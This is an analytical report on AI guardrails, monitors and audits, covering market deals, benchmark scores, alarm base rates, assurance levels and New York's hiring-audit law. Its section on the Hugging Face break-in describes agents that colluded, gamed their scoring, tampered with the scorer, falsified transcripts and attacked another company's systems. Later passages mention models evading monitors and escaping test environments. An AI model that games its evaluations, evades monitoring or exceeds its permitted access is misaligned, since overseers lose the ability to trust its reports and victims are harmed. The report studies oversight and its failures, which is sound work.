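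The buyers of these start-ups are mostly larger security companies. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), the analyst Jonathan Care says that Cisco bought Astrix and 1Password bought Apono to build controls on agents' access into their own platforms. He expects gateways and developers' own guardrails to absorb products that only detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. The largest deal is CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, which Walsh (2026) reports in *Crwd rallies on $43.9 billion Zscaler deal, Q3 beats*. Both companies sell AI security tools, but most of what they sell is ordinary cybersecurity, so the price is weak evidence of the value of AI oversight.

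Acquisitions can help a tool's customers, because a large company is less likely to run out of money. They can also make earlier test results outdated. Check Point now sells the guardrail Lakera Guard under its own name, and Agent Security Index lists another guardrail, LLM Guard, as unmaintained. A company that tested either one last year would have to check whether the results still apply.

Bundling may weaken testing further. If a guardrail comes with a platform the company already pays for, nobody has to decide separately whether to buy it, which is when someone would normally ask for evidence. This is a reasonable guess about how companies behave.

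### Regulation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's AI Act gives the Commission these powers over companies that provide models, not over companies such as banks that use someone else's model in a chatbot. Such companies make up much more of the market for guardrails than the few developers do.

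Gartner nevertheless names regulation as the main reason companies buy governance platforms. It forecasts that AI rules will cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. It advises buyers to choose a platform that supports the EU's AI Act and two voluntary standards, and that collects the "audit-ready documentation" regulators expect.

If a regulator can fine a company for poor records, the company has a sensible reason to buy software that keeps good ones, even if the software prevents no other harm. But the company then has evidence only that it kept the records.

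If the August regulatory powers matter to ordinary buyers, sales of oversight tools should have risen faster in Europe than elsewhere since the summer. Gartner's public forecast has no regional figures, so it doesn't show whether they did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

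Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others. On 8 July, one agent started leaving messages there by creating folders. Other agents found the messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

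Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it by replacing the target programs, tampering with the scorer and altering their own transcripts.

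On 11 July the effort reached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. One agent had found login details for the site and designed a malicious upload that made the server return unrelated files. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

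The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, says the team did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. That question matters most to someone shopping for a monitor. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI accepts that existing safeguards failed and says it brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its findings. The incident is strong evidence that agents can do serious damage nobody asked for, but not that any product on sale would have stopped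 them. Researchers told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

### Did the incident increase demand?

In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives at security companies and resellers cited incidents involving rogue AI agents to argue that businesses should no longer rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards. They also conceded that the incidents may not apply to most businesses, which don't run hacking tests on the most advanced models.

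CrowdStrike's results are the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. In the quarter that ended in July, the company added $333 million of recurring revenue, 51% more than a year earlier, as Willing reports. In the next quarter, the first full one after the break-in, it added $419 million, up 58% (中财网's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026)). If growth had stayed at 51%, CrowdStrike would have added about $400 million that quarter, so the acceleration accounts for about $19 million across everything it sells. That acceleration could have had many causes.

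Most of CrowdStrike's growth seems to have started earlier. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credits Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security holes in software. He mentioned it 11 times on one call with investors, according to Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, said that Mythos had got chief executives interested in cybersecurity, which he had failed to do in eight years.

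But fear of Mythos is mostly fear of hackers who use AI. A company worried about that should fix its old software and doesn't need a guardrail on its own chatbot. Palo Alto reported that surging demand for AI security helped it beat expectations in November (Alspach (2026), in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*), and MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock soars* (2026) reports that the company raised its forecast because of the "current threat environment". Prisma AIRS is still a very small part of Palo Alto's sales. Okta told investors that AI security was unlikely to materially affect its results this financial year.

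The effect of the break-in is also hard to separate from that of other news that summer. Days after it, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 controlled tests. HiddenLayer announced its tenfold growth in early September, so most of the year it measured came before either event.

Demand could still rise later. SentinelOne's finance chief warned that security budgets take several quarters or even years to change. Both industry insiders who spoke to 定焦One expect Chinese companies to start paying once AI failures have hurt them, and one compared these companies to people who neglect their health until they fall ill. The figures so far show that AI has been very good for security companies, but they can't show that the Hugging Face break-in led to many sales of AI oversight tools.

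### Questionnaires, rankings and imitation

Insurers and large customers can create demand by asking what safety products a company has installed. Cyber insurers already ask about anti-phishing training, which barely reduced clicks in the San Diego trial. If they ask about AI in the same way, a company could say it has "guardrails" after installing any product of that name, however much it misses. This is an inference from phishing, and testing it would require knowing what insurers ask and whether the answers change premiums.

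Audits may work similarly. Care advises start-ups to win over investors and buyers with numbers, such as losses reduced, analысts' time saved or audit findings closed. An audit finding is a gap that an auditor has told the company to fix, and a product can close one without reducing losses.

Rankings are a natural shortcut for a buyer choosing among more than a hundred similar products. CRN chose its ten "hottest" tools for their technical advances and the opportunities they offer resellers, after talking to executives at the companies that make them. The stated criteria are reasonable for CRN's readers, many of whom are resellers, but they don't include how many attacks a tool catches or how often it raises a false alarm. A company that picks from the list learns which products are prominent and may assume that they work.

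Gartner probably has more influence, because large companies pay for its advice. It sells a guide to governance platforms and also tells the press that these platforms are "essential". It doesn't sell a platform itself, but it sells research to the vendors too and benefits from interest in the market. Its analysts may well be right. Nobody can tell from the rankings how many purchases they cause.

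If Frank Wang is right that the industry hasn't worked out which guardrails to enforce, then buyers' goals are unclear, which DiMaggio and Powell expected to encourage imitation. Surveys may add to the pressure by making executives reluctant to be among the few without plans to adopt a measure. The consulting firm EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives about a range of responsible-AI measures and found that, for every measure, fewer than 2% had no plans to adopt it.

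In Okta's survey, 81% of security chiefs knew of agents in their organisation that no adequate security platform covered. Okta sells such a platform, and "adequate" is open to wide interpretation. Neither survey shows that anyone bought a product because others had.

### Do buyers test before they buy?

Buyers are sceptical. In Gartner's mid-2025 survey, only 19% of respondents had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect them from hallucinations, false statements that an AI model presents as fact. IDM's *Poor AI Outcomes Tied to Weak Data Governance, Gartner* describes a survey of the same size and date, in which 23% of IT leaders were very confident that their organisation could manage security and governance.

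A sceptical buyer might run a careful trial or just buy a second product. Gartner's published results don't include the most useful figure, which is how many buyers tested a tool before paying for it. Interviews like those Madfis held with school officials would help even more, especially if they included companies that looked at a product and turned it down.

Some products are easier to test than others. Of the 83 tools in the Agent Security Index, 37 are open source or have an open-source edition, so a company's engineers can try them without speaking to a salesperson. Only one of the 12 products that protect agents while they run is open source. Nine of those 12 have no public price, which makes it hard to compare costs before contacting the vendors.

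### Do governance platforms make governance 3.4 times better?

Gartner reported in February that organisations with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to "achieve high effectiveness in AI governance" than those without one. It had surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025.

This shows only that having a platform and governing AI well are correlated. The platform might improve governance, but organisations with capable staff, money and an interested board are more likely both to govern AI well and to buy a platform. An invented example with 360 organisations shows how strong a correlation these differences alone could produce. In the example, 100 organisations have a strong governance team, 260 have a weak one, and the platform has no effect.

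| | Highly effective, with platform | Highly effective, without platform |
|---|---|---|
| Strong team | 44 of 80 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Weak team | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| All organisations | 46 of 100 (46%) | 35 of 260 (13%) |

Within each row of teams, the platform makes no difference. Organisations with a platform are still 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective overall, because most of them have strong teams. Gartner could check for this by comparing organisations with similar teams and budgets, but its public summary doesn't mention doing so.

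Gartner (2025) reported other results, apparently from the same survey, that suggest something like this is going on. Organisations that regularly assess their AI systems were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI, and those that had expanded its use beyond low-risk, trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. Organisations whose managers agreed on which problems AI should solve were also over three times more likely to find significant value. It is more likely that well-run organisations do all of these things than that each one separately triples an organisation's chances.

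Similarly, EY's survey found that companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth. This result is even harder to read as cause and effect, because a monitor might prevent an expensive mistake but seems unlikely to increase sales.

Good AI governance could also be a reason organisations buy a platform, rather than a result of buying one. An organisation that already governs AI well has an inventory and written policies to put into the platform, while a disorganised one may delay buying until it has them.

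Gartner's summary also doesn't define "high effectiveness" or identify who judged it. If the managers who answered the survey rated their own organisations, some were grading a purchase they had made or approved. The summary omits the underlying percentages, too. Rises from 5% to 17% and from 25% to 85% are both 3.4-fold, but the second would matter far more to a buyer. Good governance doesn't necessarily mean less harm, since an organisation could keep complete records and still have an agent delete the wrong database.

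Governance platforms may still be useful. A large company could test one by introducing it in randomly chosen divisions first. After six months, an independent team would count the unapproved AI tools, data leaks and agent errors in divisions with and without the platform. The team would need to search every division equally thoroughly, because otherwise a platform that detects more problems would make the divisions using it look worse.

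## How well do AI guardrails and monitors perform in independent tests?

The best guardrails catch most harmful text in independent tests, but one well-known commercial service caught almost none. The rankings also change from test to test. Much less is publicly known about how well monitors perform, and most of that comes from the AI developers that run them.

### How to read a guardrail's score

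Testers give a guardrail messages that people or AI models have already labelled safe or unsafe, then count its mistakes. AI researchers call the detection rate "recall". They also report precision, the share of flagged messages that really were unsafe, and often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three invented guardrails each check 100 unsafe messages and 100 safe ones.

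| Guardrail | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 30 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 82% |
| Lenient | 70 | 1 | 70% | 1% | 99% | 82% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |

The strict and lenient guardrails have the same F1 but suit different buyers. A homework helper for young children might need the strict one, but an office assistant that blocked three in ten ordinary requests would soon lose its users. When half the messages are unsafe, as here, a guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, and one that flags each message on a coin flip has an F1 of 50%. An F1 of 60% on such a test is therefore a poor result, lower than a guardrail would get by flagging everything.

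### Comparisons by researchers

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight areas, including finance, law and social media. They took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official policies, such as bar associations' guidance for lawyers. Language models wrote more than 100,000 examples, pairing text that broke a rule with similar text that didn't. The pairs make the test harder because a guardrail can't pass just by reacting to a word like "fraud".

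The table shows the share of unsafe examples that four of the guardrails caught.

| Guardrail | Social-media messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85% | 77% | 64% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |

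Microsoft's service screens for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so it was unlikely to detect insider trading. Its result on social-media messages is harder to excuse, although social-media rules also cover matters outside those categories, such as impersonation. A bank that bought the service because of the words "content safety" would have had no protection against the financial misconduct in this test.

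Amazon's service had an F1 below 67% in every area except cybersecurity, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored higher. This is mainly a weakness of F1, since a guardrail that flags everything is unusable. F1 may also have misled the researchers. They found that a small version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than a version eight times its size, and concluded that size alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the small version's precision works out at about 50% throughout, which means it flagged safe and unsafe text at nearly the same rate, as random guessing would.

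The researchers came from universities, including Illinois and Chicago, and from Virtue AI, an AI security company. Virtue AI helped pay for the work, along with US government agencies, eBay and several foundations. None of the 19 guardrails was Virtue AI's own, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company could still benefit if its rivals look weak.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight specialised guardrails with seven general-purpose AI models, simply instructed to act as moderators, to find out whether buyers need a specialised guardrail at all. The test set combined 183,977 text, image, audio and video items from 37 existing datasets. Each system received three scores out of 100, for catching harmful requests, letting harmless ones through, and judging on sensible grounds. Part of the third score depended on whether the system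 still called the content unsafe after the researchers replaced it with a blank image or a silent clip.

Two general-purpose models, MiMo-V2.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, had the highest overall scores, at 91.9 and 87.6. The best specialised guardrail, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. It rarely flagged harmless requests, but it scored only 67 for catching harmful ones, compared with 85 and 89 for the two general-purpose models.

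A buyer needs more than one of these scores. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored a respectable 80 for catching harmful requests, but it also flagged 87% of the blank inputs, so it was evidently labeling nearly everything unsafe.

Wang's team worked at Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models were among those tested but did not come first. The team also trained three of the eight specialised guardrails itself, so only five were built by others.

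*Safety-Flag* (2026) is more favourable to specialised guardrails. All four it tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged an average of 33% of safe items. But the guardrails could miss more harm outside the subjects they were designed for. Several of the general-purpose models were small, and small models also did worst in Omni-UBench. A company that already pays for a large general-purpose model could reasonably try it as a moderator before buying a separate product, although running it on every message may cost more and would probably be slower.

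### Tests can disagree about the same guardrail

Two tests of Google's ShieldGemma pointed to opposite faults. In Poly-Guard, the smaller version caught 5% or less of the unsafe content in most areas, so it seemed far too lenient. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails and found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. The tests used different material and perhaps different settings, so each could be accurate for its own material. A buyer who read only one could try to correct the wrong fault.

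Artificial test material can also be too easy. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, report that popular moderators, including OpenAI's and Llama Guard, averaged an F1 of about 0.92 on hateful text written by an AI model. On text written and labelled by people, OpenAI's scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74.

Some of that drop may be due to wrong labels. The human-labelled collection marks the post "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as unsafe, but both moderators passed it, arguably correctly. The collection also marks as unsafe a report that police fired tear gas while a crowd called for peace.

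Disagreement about labels matters even more where the rules leave room for judgment. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a paper by two Reddit employees, compared an AI moderator with human moderators on 26,902 decisions from 398 Reddit communities. The AI moderator's F1 was 46% when the human decisions were treated as correct. Another AI model then checked each decision against the written rules and found 92% defensible. About four-fifths of the AI moderator's apparent misses were decisions the rules allowed.

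"Defensible" is a generous standard, because in 18% of cases the rules supported the opposite decision too. The judge was also an AI model, and Reddit has an interest in a favourable result. The moderator's true performance is probably somewhere between the 46% and 92% figures.

A buyer can get a more relevant figure by having two employees separately label a few hundred of the company's own messages. If they often disagree, the company should settle its policy before it compares guardrails.

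### Vendors' figures and commercial laboratories

IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets. Poly-Guard's results support IBM's claim, since Granite Guardian was among the best there too. Both Kang and colleagues and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that performance falls against determined attackers, by very different amounts for different products.

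Makers of new guardrails usually report that their own performs best. Machlovi and colleagues trained a guardrail called SafePhi on 90% of their human-labelled collection and tested it on the rest. SafePhi scored 0.89, well above OpenAI's moderator, but unlike its rivals it had been trained on these labellers' judgments.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a guardrail of that name, reports results in a more useful form, giving each model's detection rate when its threshold is set to flag no more than 5% of safe items. At that setting, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests, but only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons. Buyers could ask every vendor for figures like these, broken down by subject. These vendor figures and the independent ones come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't measure how much vendors exaggerate.

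Commercial laboratories have started to test guardrails as well. Kang and colleagues had already tested Microsoft's and Amazon's when NSS Labs (2026) announced its programme in March, so its claim that nobody had yet independently tested these products was too strong. NSS Labs also stood to benefit from the claim. Still, academic benchmarks mostly score text, and companies also need to know how a product behaves once it is connected to their own systems.

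NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, so they can't easily tune a product to pass. Keysight, which makes testing equipment, is the programme's lead partner. According to SecurityBrief UK, F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on how to test guardrails. Amazon and Microsoft sell guardrails, so they have an interest in what the tests measure, but they also know a lot about how the products work.

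A second laboratory, SecureIQLab, describes its test as "non-commissioned", which should mean that no vendor ordered it. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* lays out 32 scenarios. The laboratory planned to consider up to 20 vendors and publish before the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to Content Engine's *SecureIQLab SOCx Platform Adds AI Security Validation Across Four Methodologies*. Crash ratings became useful because many products were tested in the same way. Buyers can't choose a product from the method alone, so the value of both programmes depends on publishing scores by name, including the bad ones.

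### What developers disclose about monitors

Most guardrails check an AI agent's inputs and outputs, but an agent can also do damage through the actions it takes in between. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested open-source guardrails on agents' tasks. Some showed promise at detecting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document, but they had critical gaps in checking function calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. An agent can delete a database with a function call, so a company that uses agents also needs a tool that monitors their actions.

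OpenAI's published figures on its coding monitor only count alerts. The company has also made the stronger claim that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI's report, quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The monitor, which reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, was not running on those agents at the time.

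The claim is plausible, since hundreds of agents had discussed the plan in writing. But OpenAI already knew what the monitor needed to find, and a monitor that alerts on this case might also alert on thousands of harmless ones. An outside team could check by mixing the July transcripts with many from ordinary work and counting missed cases and false alarms.

An agent can also alter written reasoning. Henry notes that METR and Redwood's investigators judged that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been successfully falsified in places. The changes were small, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

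Newer models may make this kind of monitoring harder. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A detection rate measured on an older model could therefore be too high for a newer one.

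Anthropic is trying to get around this with interpretability, which involves reading a model's internal activity directly. It already runs some interpretability-based monitors in production, but in December 2026 Lindsey said that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This statement is more believable than most about a safety product, because Anthropic built the monitors and had little to gain from making it. But readers still can't tell from it how many bad actions the monitors miss.

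Outsiders may soon be able to measure how well AI monitors work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its internal risk teams. If those evaluators can plant bad actions and count how many the monitors catch, they could publish an independent detection rate.

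### What a monitor's alarms are worth

Monitors have the same base-rate problem as weapons scanners. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one action in 10,000 is bad. A million actions then include 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real. On a benchmark where half the actions were bad, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a very poor predictor of precision in use.

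People would need about 840 hours to check all the alarms at five minutes each. A company can reduce that time by having a second model review the alarms first. If the second model keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 89 real and 100 false alarms remain. People could check those in 16 hours, and nearly half would be real. However, the second model would also dismiss about ten bad actions that the monitor had caught.

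This works only if the two models make different mistakes, and models with similar training may misread the same harmless action. If the second model dismissed only half of the false alarms, people would still have about 5,000 to read. Someone who has just closed 50 false alarms may not read the next one carefully. A company can measure both problems by slipping known bad actions into the queue and having people review a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

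Review also takes time, so it suits a monitor that reports on finished work better than a guardrail that must block or pass a reply while the customer waits.

### Do higher scores mean fewer incidents?

None of the benchmarks above counted real incidents, so they can't show that a company with a higher-scoring guardrail has fewer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This objection is weaker for guardrail scores than for scores used to argue that a model itself will behave well, because a guardrail that recognises more fraud is better even if the improvement comes from general ability.

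In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. They found that the exercises differed widely in what testers tried and in what companies did with the results. They warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre. Red-teaming can still prevent harm if the developer fixes the problems testers find, so a buyer should ask what the developer changed afterwards.

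*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research from May and June 2026, reports that models trained on text about monitors and tests learned to evade monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. If this happens in commercial models, their safety scores could rise while their behaviour gets worse. The summary also reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately than standard tests. Replays use requests that people actually send, but they can't include kinds of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

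A company with a busy chatbot could test the link directly by randomly assigning each conversation to one of two guardrails. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends with a harmful reply under the first guardrail. By the sample-size formula used earlier for schools, the company would need about 470,000 conversations per group to detect whether the second guardrail cuts that rate in half. A large service could collect those quickly. Finding the harmful replies would be harder, because people can't read nearly a million conversations. The company would need a separate detector, applied the same way to both groups, and people to check what it found.

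### Where the tools stand on the three levels of proof

Several guardrails have shown good technical performance on particular kinds of text. IBM's has the strongest evidence, since it did well in two tests that IBM did not run. Other guardrails have failed the same tests, and a buyer can't assume that a guardrail that recognises hate speech will also recognise insider trading. There is much less public evidence on even the technical performance of monitors, because developers publish alerts and individual successes more readily than detection rates.

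Evidence of reliable daily use is thinner for both. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of overseeing AI systems while they run and found that 15 already have technology in commercial use. The rating measures availability, and Ansari warns that reliability varies a lot. The rating also assumes that the company running the AI cooperates. OpenAI's monitor could not have helped in July because nobody had switched it on for those agents.

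Neither guardrails nor monitors are effective enough yet. They have probably prevented some harm, but none of the tests here measured how much.

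## What does an AI audit prove?

A company that can't tell how much harm its guardrails and monitors prevent can still hire an auditor to examine them. How much the auditor's report proves depends on what they could see and whether they could report bad news without serious consequences for themselves.

### Paperwork, behaviour and inside access

Some audits check only how a company manages its AI. The best-known standard for these audits is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A certifier reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company makes somebody responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks and reviews its own work. A certificate can show that the company has such a process and followed it in the cases the certifier sampled. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so a company with good records can pass even if its model fails often.

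Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The certificate can still be accurate, because Schellman certified how Anthropic manages AI, and a well-managed company can set up a test environment badly. But a customer would have been wrong to read it as a promise about Claude's behaviour.

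Other audits test what a system does, often with no more access than a customer has. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 hostile requests and gets no harmful answers. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would succeed. If the service receives a million similar requests a day, it could still give nearly 1,000 harmful answers in that time. The result also applies only to the version tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

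Outsiders already do a lot of this testing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 developer reports issued at a model's release with 248 later sources, most of them entirely by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and rigorously than the developers did. But only developers could say with authority where their training data came from or how they treated the people who moderated it. Interviews with developers suggested that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

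Testing from outside also can't show whether a company has switched its monitors on, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI in July 2026. An investigator needs inside access to check that. METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI let them read its agents' transcripts and messages. An investigation like theirs can establish what happened and often why, but not how often similar things happen elsewhere in the company. The company also usually decides where the investigators may look.

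Some newer audits combine these methods. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer an examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this promising. Desai runs Schellman, so she knows the field well and profits when it grows.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe months of work inside a company or a review of a slide deck. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a report deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

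At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge one system. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

Suppose a developer says its monitor reads everything its agents do. A low-level audit might confirm that the monitor works on the system the developer presented. A higher-level audit would look for agents the monitor doesn't cover. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to make sure nobody had hidden agents or edited the logs.

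Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

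In a December 2025 survey of the field, most outside assessments fell short even of AAL-1. Most assessors had the same access as ordinary users. They typically examined a model once, under a confidential contract, and seldom looked at how the company made decisions about safety. Developers that did share private information could strongly influence when the work took place, what it covered and whether the results were published.

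Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if developers took its advice. But they rate the best work in their own field at the lowest of four levels, and this unflattering rating makes their description of current practice fairly believable. The levels rank how confident an auditor can be, and nobody has yet shown that companies audited at a higher level cause less harm.

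### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to make AI audits compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city has had to get an independent bias audit of the tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

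The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although rejected candidates might sue under other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers.

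In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. An employer can say that its recruiters merely consider the score, and an outsider can't check. The researchers called a missing audit "null compliance" because it could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

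The few audits that employers did post may not be typical either. An employer whose tool gets a bad ratio has good reason to stop using it or to decide that the law doesn't cover it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected candidate win a lawsuit. If employers respond to these incentives, the published ratios will be better than those of hiring tools in general.

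New York's state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of them never reached the department. The department accepted several of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

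The gap between one case and 17 is the most useful finding, because both teams looked at the same companies. Without the second review, the city could have reported 97% compliance. The law produced a few audits that candidates can read, which is more than they had before. But it has largely failed to inform people about hiring tools in New York, for reasons that have little to do with the audits' technical quality.

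### When the audited company pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars an auditor who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. It still lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. Audits of company accounts, factory inspections and most AI audits are arranged the same way.

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to soften a bad report whenever

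fall in the chance of keeping the client × future fees > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

In an invented example, an auditor will earn $10 million in fees over the next five years if it keeps a client, and an honest bad report would cut the chance of keeping that client from 90% to 50%. The honest report would therefore cost the auditor $4 million on average. If outsiders recheck one report in five, and getting caught would cost $5 million in fines and lost business, a soft report would cost only $1 million on average. An honest auditor may ignore this calculation, but a client who can choose among auditors may end up with one who acts on it.

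Brundage and colleagues cite two failures of financial auditing, Enron and Wirecard, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Both companies collapsed after their auditors had missed or tolerated huge frauds. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor that specialises in those models would have few clients, and losing any one of them could badly hurt its business.

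### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In India, researchers tested whether different rules would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, the western state of Gujarat had required many of its most polluting industrial plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, which could shut the plant down.

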